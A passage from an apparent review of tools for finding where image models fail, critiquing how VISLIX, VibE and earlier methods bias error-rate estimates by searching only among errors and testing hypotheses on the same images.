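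Tests with planted failures can hide this problem. In SpotCheck, the models failed on nearly every image in a planted region, so a method that collected only errors still found the right region. Real weaknesses are usually milder. If a model misses 30% of the pedestrians in some condition and 10% overall, most of the pictures from that condition show pedestrians it detected.

The remedy is to treat the description as a rule and measure the error rate on every image that fits it, or on a sample of those images chosen without looking at the errors. Johnson and colleagues used such a sample, but they drew it from the same images that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched. Sampling this way corrects for picking out errors, but the error rate could still be high by chance in that collection, and checking for that requires new images.

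### Tools that let people test their guesses

One participant in the 2023 study wanted to retrieve other images while writing a description, to check how good the description was. Later tools, including *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), allow this. *VISLIX* groups a detector's false alarms and missed objects, uses language models to explain each group in sentences, and lets the user search for further cases. It groups them by both the object and its surroundings, so it can separate cars missed at airports from cars missed behind motorcycles.

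Six experts on driver assistance systems tried it on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. One of them suspected that snow caused problems and searched for cars in snowy weather. In the resulting group, the detector had five false alarms and eight missed cars, with a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, which implies only three correct detections. Its recall over all the validation images was 78%.

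The way VISLIX searches made it almost inevitable that snow would look bad in this comparison. VISLIX writes explanations only for errors, searches those explanations, and then adds correct detections only if their features are very close to those of an error already in the group. A car that the detector easily found in a snowy street might therefore never be counted. A fair test would collect all the cars in snow first and then count how many the detector missed.

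The experts' hypotheses came from the validation images and were tested on the same images. Yan and colleagues leave searching beyond this set to future work. They asked the experts what they thought of the tool and its explanations, but did not measure how many of the experts' conclusions were correct. Some explanations were plainly wrong. For one group of dogs partly hidden by towels and pillows, the program wrote that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of dogs.

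Looking at the pictures helped in other ways. The experts noticed that some "false alarms" were real cars that the annotators had missed, which a table of error rates would not show. Yan and colleagues also retrained the person detector on training images similar to eight groups that the experts had saved. The detector's mean average precision rose from 75.4% to about 79%, while the same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. The groups were useful for choosing training images, but this does not show whether the written explanations were right.

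*VibE* (2025) describes a tool that comes closer to a fair test. A user who suspects that a property is linked to failures can use CLIP to search the entire dataset for images with that property and see whether the model generally does poorly on them. The user can also filter the matches by performance before saving them as a group, which would reintroduce the original problem. The search still uses the dataset that suggested the property, so it does not replace a check on new images.

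No later user study appears to have checked people's hypotheses on images not used in the search. A tester with enough labels could run this check. If three people each described Domino's 20 groups, they would produce at most 60 different hypotheses. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests, about 60 new matching images per hypothesis would give at least an 80% chance of confirming that the error rate is above an average of 10%, if the true rate is 30%. Someone who does not know the model's answers should choose these images, so that its errors cannot influence which ones count as a match.
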